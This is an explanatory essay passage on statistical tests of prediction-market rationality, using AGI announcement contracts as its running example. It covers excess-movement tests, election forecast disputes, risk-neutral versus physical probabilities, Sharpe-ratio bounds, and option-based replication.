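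### Testing many forecasts at once

An analyst can check how much a price has moved before the contract settles. Augenblick and Rabin define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and show that the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty between them. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are moving too much. If they repeatedly become very certain with hardly any movement, they are moving too little.

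For a single change from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*). This is the profit from holding 1 − 2*p* Yes shares while the price changes, or 2*p* − 1 No shares if *p* is above 50%. The test therefore checks whether someone who always bought the less likely side would have made money. If so, prices had been too extreme and tended to return towards 50%.

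Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Size | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that gives baseball teams' chances during a game | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange, during matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

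The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Random reporting errors are unlikely to explain this, because at a true belief of 50% the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The excess movement also looks like a personal habit. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts.

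Betfair's prices nearly passed. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the ratio fell from 1.05 to 1.01. The baseball algorithm failed because its probabilities moved too little, even though it was built on the results of similar past games. This may be because it stops using parts of a game's history that it used earlier, so its later probabilities don't build on its earlier ones as a consistent forecaster's would.

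The market result is encouraging for prediction markets, but Betfair's matches lasted hours and drew a lot of money. In a long contract, the settlement discount also affects how much the price should move. If traders want 4% a year, a No share bought at 86 cents has to gain about 2 cents over 210 days, so the Yes price should fall by about 2 cents on average. That predictable fall lowers the expected movement by roughly 14%, and could hide most of an excess like the volunteers'. Risk aversion can also create a drift and change how much movement is acceptable.

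### What one contract can show

Little movement in a single contract shows almost nothing about whether its price is rational. If the hazard rate is constant, a perfectly rational price that starts at 14% has an 86% chance of sliding to zero with negligible movement. Low movement could also mean that nobody is trading, and the movement test cannot separate the two cases.

A single jump also shows little. If OpenAI announced AGI tomorrow, the price would go from 14 cents to a dollar, and the movement would be 0.74, six times the budget. If traders are rational, that should happen with 14% of such contracts on average.

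Only repeated large swings are strong evidence that a price isn't a rational forecast. Augenblick and Rabin prove an upper limit on the sum of squared daily price changes that a rational forecaster exceeds at most 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of news. For a contract starting at 14%, the limit is 1.90, about 16 times the expected total of 0.12. A price would reach that limit in 210 days by moving 9.5 points every day.

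The limit is so high because it allows for the most unfavorable pattern of news. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the same formula gives 2.69, but simulations suggest the true limit is nearer 1.31. With one ordinary pattern of steady signals, only 5% of rational forecasts moved more than about 0.65. An analyst who assumes a particular pattern can therefore reject more price histories, but the result depends on that assumption.

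The alternative is to pool contracts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the usual statistical test only when total movement is at least 3, which takes 25 contracts at 0.12 each. Detecting a moderate error takes far more, because results vary widely between contracts. The table shows roughly how many independent contracts, each starting at 14%, would give an 80% chance of detecting excess movement at the 5% significance level.

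| Excess movement | News arrives evenly | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 65 | 200 |

No exchange has anything like 1,200 independent contracts on AGI. Kalshi's ladders include contracts with different deadlines, but a single announcement would settle many of them at once. If the movements of any two contracts had a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 contracts would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. A better sample would pool settled contracts on model releases, benchmark scores and rankings from many months and companies. It could show whether traders in AI contracts generally overreact, though it would be weak evidence about any one AGI price.

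### A dispute over election forecasts

During the last five months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning anywhere from 55% to 85%. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that election forecasts had moved far too much. He treated a forecast as the price of an option that pays out if a candidate gets enough votes. If the final vote is very uncertain, that price should stay near 50% and hardly react to polls. Otherwise, someone could expect to profit by buying from the forecaster when the probability was low and selling when it was high.

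Clayton (2019) replied in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* that greater uncertainty pulls the forecast towards 50% for any given state of the polls but also makes the polls move more, and that in a simple model the two effects cancel out. If the candidates start level and the lead changes at random, then halfway to election day either candidate's probability of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, however much the polls swing.

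Clayton's example also fits the movement budget. A race that starts at 50% has a budget of 0.25. Halfway through, its probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. The race therefore uses a third of its budget in the first half and the rest in the second. A forecast could also stay at 50% until the last day, but only if nearly all the news came at the end.

Clayton's argument is stronger. A forecaster who consistently updates on new information automatically produces a martingale, and a range of 55% to 85% doesn't prove a mistake. If the forecast starts at 70%, the expected sum of its squared changes is 0.21. A 30-point swing contributes 0.09 to that sum if it happens in one step and much less if it happens gradually. A forecast that moves too much also doesn't offer arbitrage in the strict sense, because trading against it makes money on average but can still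 lose in any one election.

Taleb was right about the narrower point that a forecaster who underestimates how much the polls might change will give probabilities that are too extreme and that later tend to return towards 50%. The movement test is meant to detect this error, but it requires data from many elections. In the comments on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), Clayton and a co-author of a response to him discussed whether anyone could check FiveThirtyEight's published series for the martingale property. A check is possible, but one campaign provides only one series, as does one AGI contract.

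### Why a price can fall almost every day

A long run of small falls in the price of a contract with a deadline usually doesn't show that the market reacts too slowly. Traders sometimes think it does, reasoning that if everyone could see the price falling, someone should have sold earlier. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The correct price starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and keeps falling with each roll until it reaches 0%.

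Selling Yes in advance makes no money on average, because the milestone could be reached on any day, which would send the price to 100%. For the AGI contract with a constant hazard rate, a seller of Yes has a more than 99.9% chance each day of gaining 0.06 cents and a less than 0.1% chance of losing about 86 cents, which average out to zero.

Even without a deadline, a contract at 14% will fall more often than it rises as traders learn more, because it is more likely to end at zero than at a dollar. In the earlier example of a model launch, the price had an 80% chance of falling 9 points and a 20% chance of rising 36 points. A fall is more likely, but the average change is zero. Contracts near 50% have much less of this skew.

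Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, looked for this decay in Polymarket contracts on regulation, military action and company news. For contracts that eventually resolved Yes, he measured the share of the total price change that happened before the event. A negative share means the price fell before the event. The median was negative in all six groups, from −0.16 to −0.88.

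Nechepurenko subtracted the fall that passing time alone should cause, which can make it look as if traders had bet the wrong way. For formal regulatory decisions since 2024, this moved the median from −0.21 to −0.02, so passing time explained nearly all of the original value. For regulatory announcements in the same period, the median stayed at about −0.8, so something else was pushing prices down. These results are tentative because only 88 of 12,708 contracts had usable data, and only 12 of those gave stable results when he changed the assumed time of the event.

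An analyst can judge whether a falling AGI price is reasonable by comparing it with the decay that the hazard rate implies. A constant hazard rate implies a fall from 14% to about 7% over the first 105 days if nothing happens. A fall to 2% would need another explanation, such as a change in OpenAI's plans. A price still at 14% would mean that traders had become more confident of an announcement in the time left.

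### Frequent small updates and noise

The movement budget also implies an expected number of updates. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa considers someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and changes it in steps of one percentage point. The budget is 0.25 and each step uses 0.0001, so reaching certainty takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five updates a week. For an AGI contract at 14% with 210 days left, the same calculation gives about 1,200 one-point steps, or nearly six a day.

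A critic named Lawrence objected that the number of steps depends heavily on their size. With 10-point steps, the same person would need only 25 steps. He also described someone whose 50% estimate comes from a catastrophe that could happen without warning at any time in the next ten years. Her estimate would typically change by about a tenth of a point each week, and she could expect only 0.5 changes of more than one point over the decade.

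Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that both patterns are possible for a rational person. Kwa thinks the evidence on AI allows many small updates, and Lawrence is less sure that this applies to most people. They advise against trying to update a set number of times. Their calculation is more useful for spotting excessive updating. One reader reported moving by 5 points every one to three weeks. The budget allows about 100 such moves from a starting probability of 50%, or 10 a year over a decade, and the reader was making at least 17 a year.

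Many small changes in a market price may be noise. Suppose the true value stays the same, but the last trade is sometimes at the bid and sometimes at the ask. Each error affects two price changes, one when it appears and one when it disappears, so it adds twice its square to the movement. The May 2026 resale of Polymarket AGI shares at a 14% loss, from about 12.5 cents to 10.7, suggests errors of about a cent in either direction. The table shows how much false movement this would add over 210 days, as a share of the 0.12 budget.

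| Random error in the price | Daily prices | Weekly prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent up or down | 35% | 5% |
| 2 cents up or down | 140% | 20% |

An analyst who used daily trade prices could easily mistake the bid-ask spread for irrational behavior. Weekly prices reduce the problem, and the movement test works for any choice of dates. Midpoints between bid and ask also help, unless the quotes are out of date.

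Noise also makes price changes reverse. If a price is a cent too high today, it will probably fall tomorrow. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Overall, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall than by another rise. Its author had expected momentum, with a rise on one day followed by another the next, because users are slow to revise their forecasts. The reversals were strongest in questions with few predictions, where one person can shift the median.

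The largest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it disappeared after two days. This momentum is too small to support the common complaint that Metaculus forecasts lag well behind the news. Slower errors are still possible, since a forecast that takes a year to adjust to new evidence might show hardly any correlation from one day to the next.

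### Why a median date can drift

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to test than forecasts of whether it will arrive by a fixed date, because the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, should be a martingale, while the median arrival date needn't be.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in each year, given that it hasn't arrived before. Her median date is always between six and seven years away, so it gets a year later with every year that passes without AGI. She can predict this without having made a mistake. Her mean date also gets a year later after a first year without AGI, moving from ten years after the start to eleven. But there was a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in that first year and make the mean nine years earlier, so the expected change was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The mean is therefore a martingale, even though it gets later in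 most years.

Even the average change in a median forecast can be predictable. A forecaster might see a 60% chance of AGI in 2045 and a 40% chance of AGI in 2030, and know that she will soon learn which is right. Her median today is 2045. After the news, it will be either 2045 or 2030, with a probability-weighted average of 2039, so she should expect her median to move six years earlier on average. If the two probabilities were swapped, she should expect it to move six years later.

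There is also no general limit on how much mean dates can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person could produce any series of expected values, however erratic, if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Unlike probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, dates have no natural scale, so an analyst testing a series of mean dates would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each point.

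Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median for general AI moved 31 months earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. The probability of general AI by a fixed date is a better test of whether the forecasters were rational than the shift in the median alone. In October 2025, forecasters gave it a 50% chance by June 2033. The latest median and upper quartile imply a chance of a little over 60% by the same date. If news arrived evenly, a typical change over about ten months would have been 16 percentage points, so a rise of 10 or 12 points is ordinary.

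### When most errors point the same way

Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic, raises a different doubt. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

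A pattern like this is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it would be if the questions were independent. If forecasters gave medians for 20 independent quantities, each would have a 50% chance of turning out higher, and the chance that at least 16 did would be only 0.6%. But AI forecasts are closely connected. Better models score higher on benchmarks, attract more customers and bring in money for even larger models, so a surprise in the general pace of progress would push most results in the same direction.

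In a simple example, forecasters think there is a 25% chance of fast progress. If it happens, each of 20 quantities has a 90% chance of exceeding its median forecast. Otherwise, each has about a 37% chance. Each quantity still has a 50% chance overall, so each forecast is reasonable. But the chance that at least 16 of the 20 exceed their medians is 24%, about 40 times what it would be if the questions were independent.

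The errors Todd found are therefore weak evidence that forecasters were irrational, and better evidence that they put too little weight on fast progress. The strength of that evidence depends on the full range of probabilities they gave. A result above the median is unremarkable, but if results kept landing where forecasters had put only a 1% chance, the common cause would no longer excuse the errors, because forecasters should have allowed for it in each forecast.

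The differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Company leaders may have known more than superforecasters because they could see unreleased models. But the most optimistic group will look best after a period of fast progress even if it had no special knowledge, and the same leaders might look worst after a slow period.

Repeated fast surprises would be more convincing. If each of three separate periods had a 25% chance of a fast surprise, the chance of three in a row would be under 2%. Forecasters who had learned from the first two would also have raised their estimates before the third. This test requires scoring forecasts made at the start of each period, so that the same surprise isn't counted several times.

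Even if forecasters were proven to underestimate AI, AGI contracts would not necessarily be too cheap. Benchmark scores and revenue measure AI's capabilities and sales, but an AGI announcement also depends on what a company chooses to say. Forecasters could therefore be too cautious about progress and too confident that a company will announce AGI.

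## Risk premiums and the range of probabilities behind one price

Most of the checks so far treat a price as a probability, apart from allowing for interest. That is right only if a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens. AGI might make some traders rich and put others out of work, so a dollar could be worth much less to them, or much more, if AGI arrives than if it doesn't.

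Suppose a contract on an announcement of AGI within a year trades at 13 cents, and the exchange pays enough interest to make up for the wait. The 13% is then a risk-neutral probability, the one traders would hold at that price if a dollar had the same value to them in both outcomes. The probability they actually hold, called the physical probability, can be very different.

### From a price to a probability

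Let *p* be the physical probability, *q* the price, and *φ* the value of a dollar after an announcement divided by its value without one. A trader who buys one more Yes share gains 1 − *q* dollars if the announcement comes and loses *q* dollars if it doesn't. She stops buying when the expected gain and the expected loss are worth the same to her:

*φ* × *p* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*

Solving for *p* gives

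*p* = *q* ÷ [*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*q*]

If a dollar is worth half as much after the announcement, *p* is 0.13 ÷ 0.565, or 23%. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) uses the same formula to relate option prices to beliefs.

Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their wealth raised to some power. With a power of 2, a trader whose wealth doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before.

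| Change in traders' wealth if AGI is announced | Relative value of a dollar (*φ*) | Probability behind a 13-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.25 | 37% |
| Rises 41% | 0.5 | 23% |
| Rises 10% | 0.83 | 15% |
| No change | 1 | 13% |
| Falls 10% | 1.23 | 11% |
| Falls 29% | 2 | 7% |
| Halves | 4 | 4% |

The middle rows are probably the most realistic for the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, which pay on an announcement, because a company could call its latest model AGI for publicity without doubling anyone's wealth. The outer rows matter more for a contract on AI that does most of the work in the economy. In the extreme case where nobody survived to spend the winnings, *φ* would be zero and the price would put no upper limit on the probability.

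Traders also differ in how AGI would affect them. An investor with a lot of AI shares (*φ* = 0.5) and a programmer who expects to lose her job if AGI arrives (*φ* = 2) might both put the chance of an announcement at 20%. The investor would pay at most 11 cents for a Yes share, while the programmer would pay up to 33 cents for one as insurance. They can trade with each other at any price in between, even though they agree on the probability.

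### Manski's objection and a reply

Even if AGI had no effect on the value of a dollar, a price might not match traders' average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who care only about expected dollars. Each bets a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, and traders with large budgets are no more optimistic than those with small ones.

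At 13 cents, 13 traders with a dollar each can buy 100 Yes shares between them, and 87 traders with a dollar each can buy 100 No shares at 87 cents. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so a price of 13 cents means that 13% of traders put the chance above 13% and 87% put it below. It doesn't reveal how far above or below:

- If the 87% think an announcement is impossible and the others put the chance just above 13%, the average belief is about 1.7%.
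- If the 87% put the chance just below 13% and the others are certain of an announcement, the average is about 24%.

In general, the average belief can lie anywhere between *q*² and 2*q* − *q*². Manski shows that these bounds still hold if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price after seeing it. He suggests that asking people directly for their probabilities, as surveys of AI experts do, may work better.

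Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski's result depends on traders betting everything they have, however small their disagreement with the price. In their main model traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Such a trader buys a number of shares equal to

wealth × (belief − price) ÷ [price × (1 − price)]

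A negative number means the trader buys No. Because each trader's bet grows in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different beliefs.

The two models can give different prices for the same beliefs. Suppose that 20 of 100 traders put the chance of an announcement at 45%, the other 80 put it at 5%, and each has $100. The average belief is 13%. Under logarithmic utility, the price is also 13 cents. Each of the 20 spends about $37 betting on an announcement, and each of the 80 spends about $62 betting against it. In Manski's model, everyone bets the full $100, and the price is 20 cents.

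Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders with other attitudes to risk, whose beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points. The price was usually within about a point of the average belief, with the largest gaps near 0 and 100%. They also compared betting prices for American football games with the probabilities stated by about 1,320 entrants per game in a forecasting contest. Prices were generally close to the entrants' average forecast, and where they differed, the price was further from 50%. They call Manski's model a worst case, and the football data support that view.

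An AGI contract is a harder case than a football game because its price is near zero and beliefs about AGI probably vary by far more than 10 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event changes traders' wealth only through their bets, which is reasonable for football but doubtful for AGI. If an AGI announcement doubled everyone's wealth, a 13-cent price in their logarithmic model would correspond to an average belief of 23%. They answer much of Manski's objection but don't address how AGI would affect the value of money.

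### Limiting how good a bet can be

Ruling out arbitrage puts no useful limit on the physical probability. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, notes that nobody can reproduce an event contract's payoff by trading an underlying asset before the outcome is known. A price of 13 cents is therefore consistent with any probability above 0 and below 100%. To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume that traders wouldn't pass up an extremely attractive bet.

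The usual measure of an investment's attractiveness is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of the return. A Yes share has an expected profit of *p* − *q* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the price *q* is 13 cents and the probability *p* is 23%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.42, or 0.24.

Hansen and Jagannathan showed in 1991 how Sharpe ratios are related to the value of a dollar. As *Asset Pricing Through the Lens of the Hansen-Jagannathan Bound* (2020) explains, their bound is a minimum for how much that value must vary across outcomes if a model is to fit the returns on actual assets. As a formula:

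|Sharpe ratio| ≤ *σ*(*m*) ÷ *E*(*m*)

Here *m* is the stochastic discount factor, which is today's price of a dollar paid only in a given outcome, divided by that outcome's probability. *E*(*m*) is its average and *σ*(*m*) its standard deviation. In words, an asset can offer a large reward for risk only if a dollar is worth very different amounts in different outcomes. Otherwise traders would buy the asset, raising its price and shrinking the reward.

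For the 23% example, *m* is 0.13 ÷ 0.23 = 0.57 after an announcement and 0.87 ÷ 0.77 = 1.13 without one. Its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.24, the same as the Sharpe ratio. With only two outcomes, the bound always holds with equality.

Cochrane and Saa-Requejo (2000), in *Beyond Arbitrage*, use this relationship to price assets. They assume a maximum Sharpe ratio and work out which option prices are consistent with it when nobody can replicate the option perfectly. An earlier version (1996) includes the case of a trader who can adjust a hedge only occasionally.

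They start from known probabilities and look for the possible prices. If traders put the chance of an announcement at 13%, a cap of 0.5 would let the price differ from 13 cents by at most 0.5 × √(0.13 × 0.87), or 17 cents, so it could be anything up to 30 cents. Going from a price to a probability takes another step, because the standard deviation depends on the unknown probability. With *h* as the cap, the condition is

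|*p* − *q*| ≤ *h* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

and the highest and lowest probabilities that satisfy it are

*p* = [2*q* + *h*² ± *h*√(*h*² + 4*q*(1 − *q*))] ÷ [2(1 + *h*²)]

For a price of 13 cents and a cap of 0.5, the range is about 4% to 37%. If the condition had *q*(1 − *q*) under the square root instead, the range would be −4% to 30%, where the lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low.

The range of probabilities widens with the time to the deadline. Expected returns grow in proportion to time, but their standard deviation grows only with the square root of time if returns are independent from year to year. A cap of 0.5 a year on the ratio of expected return to standard deviation therefore becomes a cap of 1 over four years.

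| Time to deadline | Cap for the whole period | Probabilities behind a 13-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 9–19% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 7–24% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 4–37% |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 2–48% |
| 4 years | 1 | 1–62% |

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44% in April 2026, with 3.75 years to run. Under the same cap, that price is consistent with probabilities from 12% to 82%.

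### Choosing the cap

The stock market is the natural benchmark for the cap. US shares have had a long-run Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 a year. By the Hansen-Jagannathan bound, the value of a dollar must vary at least enough to explain that ratio, so a much lower cap would be inconsistent with share prices. Allowing for bets with twice the stock market's Sharpe ratio means a cap of about 1, which gives a range of 1% to 62% for a 13-cent price over just one year.

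The cap of 0.5 also applies to the contract on its own. A trader could combine the contract with shares, and if their returns were uncorrelated and each had a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the best mixture would have a ratio of 0.71. Shares that rise or fall with AI news could partly hedge the contract and narrow the range of probabilities.

Historical premiums are an uncertain guide because premiums change. Buyers of stock index options used to lose a lot of money on average, apparently a high price for insurance against crashes. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, find that this premium has shrunk over the past 15 years. They note that it may have come from frictions among the firms that sell options rather than from investors' attitudes to risk. A cap based on the old premiums could be too high today.

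A cap also assumes that someone will take a very good bet. An investment fund might put millions of dollars into a bet with a Sharpe ratio of 1, but Polymarket's AGI order book is far too small for that. A bet that good could go unnoticed there, so even the 4% to 37% range isn't guaranteed.

A trader who stakes $50, however, has little reason to demand a premium for the risk of losing it. The only remaining premium comes from AGI changing the value of money. For a contract on an announcement, that effect probably moves the probability by a few points, as in the middle rows of the first table. The full range is better understood as the largest error that risk premiums could cause than as a typical one.

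The Sharpe ratio also has a technical flaw as a measure of good bets. A free ticket that pays a dollar with 13% probability is an arbitrage, since it can't lose money. But its Sharpe ratio is 0.39 (an expected payoff of $0.13 divided by a standard deviation of $0.34), so a cap of 0.5 wouldn't exclude it. Cochrane and Saa-Requejo therefore rule out arbitrage separately.

Bernardo and Ledoit (2000), in *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing*, avoid the problem by limiting the gain-loss ratio, the expected gain on a bet divided by the expected loss. This ratio is infinite for the free ticket. They prove that capping it is equivalent to capping the ratio of the highest to the lowest value of a dollar across outcomes, with each value measured relative to a benchmark investor's. If that investor cares only about expected dollars, a gain-loss cap of 4 on an AGI contract means *φ* must be between ¼ and 4.

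| Price of a one-year contract | Sharpe ratio of at most 0.5 | Gain-loss ratio of at most 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.7–27% | 1.3–17% |
| 13 cents | 4–37% | 4–37% |
| 50 cents | 28–72% | 20–80% |

The two caps agree at 13 cents but not at other prices. Černý and Hodges show that each cap corresponds to a different assumption about investors' preferences, so choosing one means making that assumption about traders. For a contract priced at 5 cents, the gain-loss cap seems the better choice, because the Sharpe ratio understates how attractive a cheap contract with a large payoff can be.

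Both calculations also assume that traders have a definite probability in mind. Boyarchenko, Cerrato and colleagues (2014) extend the Sharpe-ratio method to investors who don't fully trust their own model of what an asset will pay. Many traders in AGI contracts are in that position, because they have to guess how an exchange would treat a vague statement from OpenAI.

### How much a risk-neutral probability can move

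A physical probability that starts at 13% has an expected movement of 0.13 × 0.87, or 0.113, before the contract settles. A risk-neutral probability can move more or less than that on average, even if traders are rational.

Augenblick and Lazarus illustrate this with the earlier example of two coin tosses, in which the physical probability of two heads is 25%. If a dollar is worth three times as much when both coins land heads, a contract that pays a dollar in that case costs 50 cents, which implies an expected movement of 0.25. But the first coin lands tails half the time, which sends the price from 50 cents to zero. The average movement is therefore 0.3125, a quarter more than the price implies.

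They then prove how large this excess can be. Their result assumes that traders update rationally and that *φ* stays constant during the life of the contract. Rearranged for a contract with price *q* and physical probability *p*, the limits on average movement are:

- *q*(1 − *p*) if a dollar is worth more after the event
- *p*(1 − *q*) if a dollar is worth less after the event

| Relative value of a dollar after AGI | Physical probability | Limit on average movement | Excess over 0.113 |
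|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 37% | 0.33 | 188% |
| Half | 23% | 0.20 | 77% |
| The same | 13% | 0.113 | none |
| Double | 7% | 0.121 | 7% |
| Four times | 4% | 0.125 | 11% |

Prices reach these limits only if they move slowly in one direction and occasionally jump all the way in the other. An AGI contract with a constant hazard rate would follow this pattern, which Augenblick and Lazarus regard as rather perverse. If a dollar is worth half as much after AGI, its average movement is 0.20, exactly at the limit. If a dollar is worth twice as much, the average is only 0.06, about half of what the price implies.

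Augenblick and Lazarus tested their limit using options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1996 to 2018. The prices of options with different strike prices imply a risk-neutral probability that the index will end in a particular range. They divided returns into ranges five percentage points wide and followed the probability of one range against the next, for example a return of −5% to 0% against 0% to 5%. They used minute-by-minute quotes from 30 randomly chosen days to estimate how much of the movement was noise.

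Noise explained about a third of the excess, but the remaining movement was still more than twice what the starting prices implied. Explaining it would require a dollar to be worth at least 55 times as much after the lower return as after the higher one. That corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 1,075, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 175, while economists usually assume a value below 10. For five of the seven pairs of ranges they relied on, no value of *φ* was large enough. In a later version, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2025) still find that option prices routinely break the limit.

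The excess varied over time and had disappeared in the data for 2016 to 2018. It was larger for contracts that lasted longer, which fits the idea that people overreact to weak news about distant outcomes. Changes in *φ* could in principle explain the excess too, but overreaction looks like the better explanation, because the excess rose with measures of overreaction and showed no detectable relation to swings in investors' attitude to risk.

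These are some of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. If an AGI contract also moved too much, that would be weak evidence of a problem specific to traders' beliefs about AI.

### Where the assumptions fail for an AGI contract

The test is meant to check whether traders update rationally. Their starting probability can be badly mistaken, as long as they respond correctly to news. Augenblick and Lazarus show that a wrong starting belief affects prices in the same way as a different *φ*. Traders who say 13% when the evidence supports 23% produce the same prices as well-informed traders who value a dollar half as much after AGI. The test therefore might reveal that traders keep changing their minds for no good reason, but not that they have been too sceptical about AGI from the start.

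The test also requires knowing in which outcome a dollar is worth more. For the stock market, Augenblick and Lazarus assume that a dollar is worth more after a lower return, when investors are poorer. Nobody knows this for AGI, and the answer may differ between the investor and the programmer. An analyst who allows for both possibilities and any value of *φ* has to accept an average movement of up to 0.87 for a contract at 13 cents. That limit is almost eight times the usual budget, and hardly any set of price histories would exceed it.

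The assumption that *φ* stays constant is harder to defend for AGI than for two neighboring stock returns over a few weeks. News about who would own advanced AI, or whether governments would share its profits, could change the value of a dollar after AGI without changing the chance that AGI is announced. If that chance stayed at 20% while *φ* rose from 0.5 to 2, the price would triple from 11 to 33 cents.

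Augenblick and Lazarus have a partial answer. Rational traders can't expect the value of a dollar in a given outcome to swing back and forth predictably, and in their simulations even large uncertainty about *φ* added little movement. Their answer works less well in a market with few traders. If the programmer stops trading and the investor takes her place, the price can fall without any news.

Options and AGI contracts also differ in how waiting for payment affects their prices. Options with the same expiry date all pay on that date, so interest affects them equally and cancels out when Augenblick and Lazarus compare their prices. An AGI contract may pay Yes buyers before No buyers, and on Polymarket the two prices always add up to about a dollar, so comparing them doesn't remove the settlement discount. The resulting drift in the price can look like a risk premium.

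The limit applies to an average over many contracts. Augenblick and Lazarus had 1,809 price histories covering 23 years, while the AGI ladders have only a handful of closely related contracts. The correction for noise also needs frequent quotes, which a thinly traded AGI contract may not have.

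## AI shares and options as partial hedges for milestone contracts

To learn when markets expect AGI, one can look at the shares of AI companies, in which investors hold trillions of dollars, as well as at AGI contracts, which have a few thousand dollars of offers. But share prices also reflect expectations about everything else. Nvidia's shares have at times cost about 48 times the company's annual earnings, compared with about 30 for the average company on the Nasdaq exchange. Five years of profit growth 10% a year faster than the average would justify that gap, and ordinary demand for AI chips could produce such growth without AGI.

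Estimating the chance of AGI from the value of a company that builds the most advanced models requires assumptions about what the company would be worth with and without AGI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). If the company would be worth $1 trillion without AGI and $5 trillion with it, that price implies a 7.5% chance of AGI. If the two values were $0.5 trillion and $3 trillion, the same price would imply 32%. Nobody knows which pair is closer to the truth, and neither calculation gives a date.

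Other suggestions include the interest rates on universities' debt, since AGI could make degrees much less valuable, and the share of national income invested in AI. Both require even more assumptions. Share prices are most useful for checking a contract when shares or options can reproduce its payoff.

### A contract that options can price

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose an event contract pays $1 if Anthropic's shares close at $120 or more on a date three months away. Call options that expire on the same day cost $6.80 with a strike of $115, $5.65 with a strike of $120 and $4.65 with a strike of $125. These prices are invented but plausible for a volatile share that trades at $97.

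Buying the $115 option and selling the $120 option costs $1.15 and pays up to $5, so a fifth of this pair costs 23 cents and pays up to $1. A fifth of the $120 and $125 pair costs 20 cents and also pays up to $1.

| Share price on the date | Event contract | A fifth of the $115/$120 pair | A fifth of the $120/$125 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $118 | 0 | 60¢ | 0 |
| $120 | $1 | $1 | 0 |
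| $123 | $1 | $1 | 60¢ |
| $125 or more | $1 | $1 | $1 |

A fifth of the $115/$120 pair always pays at least as much as the contract, and a fifth of the $120/$125 pair never pays more, so the contract should cost between 20 and 23 cents. If Yes traded at 28 cents, a trader could buy No for 72 cents and a fifth of the $115/$120 pair for 23 cents, and receive at least $1 for 95 cents. US share options come in lots of 100 shares, so one lot of each option would match 500 event contracts.

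The trade works even if traders value a dollar more when the share price is high, because that affects the contract and the options equally. Replication therefore determines the contract's price, but the physical probability that the contract pays out remains unknown.

Trading costs widen the range. If each option has a 10-cent gap between bid and ask, it becomes 18 to 25 cents. Strikes $1 apart would match the contract more closely, but the trader would need whole options instead of fifths, and the same 10-cent gaps would widen the range to about 11 to 32 cents.

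### Before and after Anthropic's listing

Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing had eight possible outcomes, including no listing by the end of 2027. In early November, Anthropic had no public share price to compare with the contract, but an analyst could still check whether the outcomes' prices were consistent with each other. At the prices Polymarket displayed, buying one Yes share on every outcome cost $1.14 and paid $1, while buying one No share on every outcome cost $7.12 and paid $7, so there was no arbitrage.

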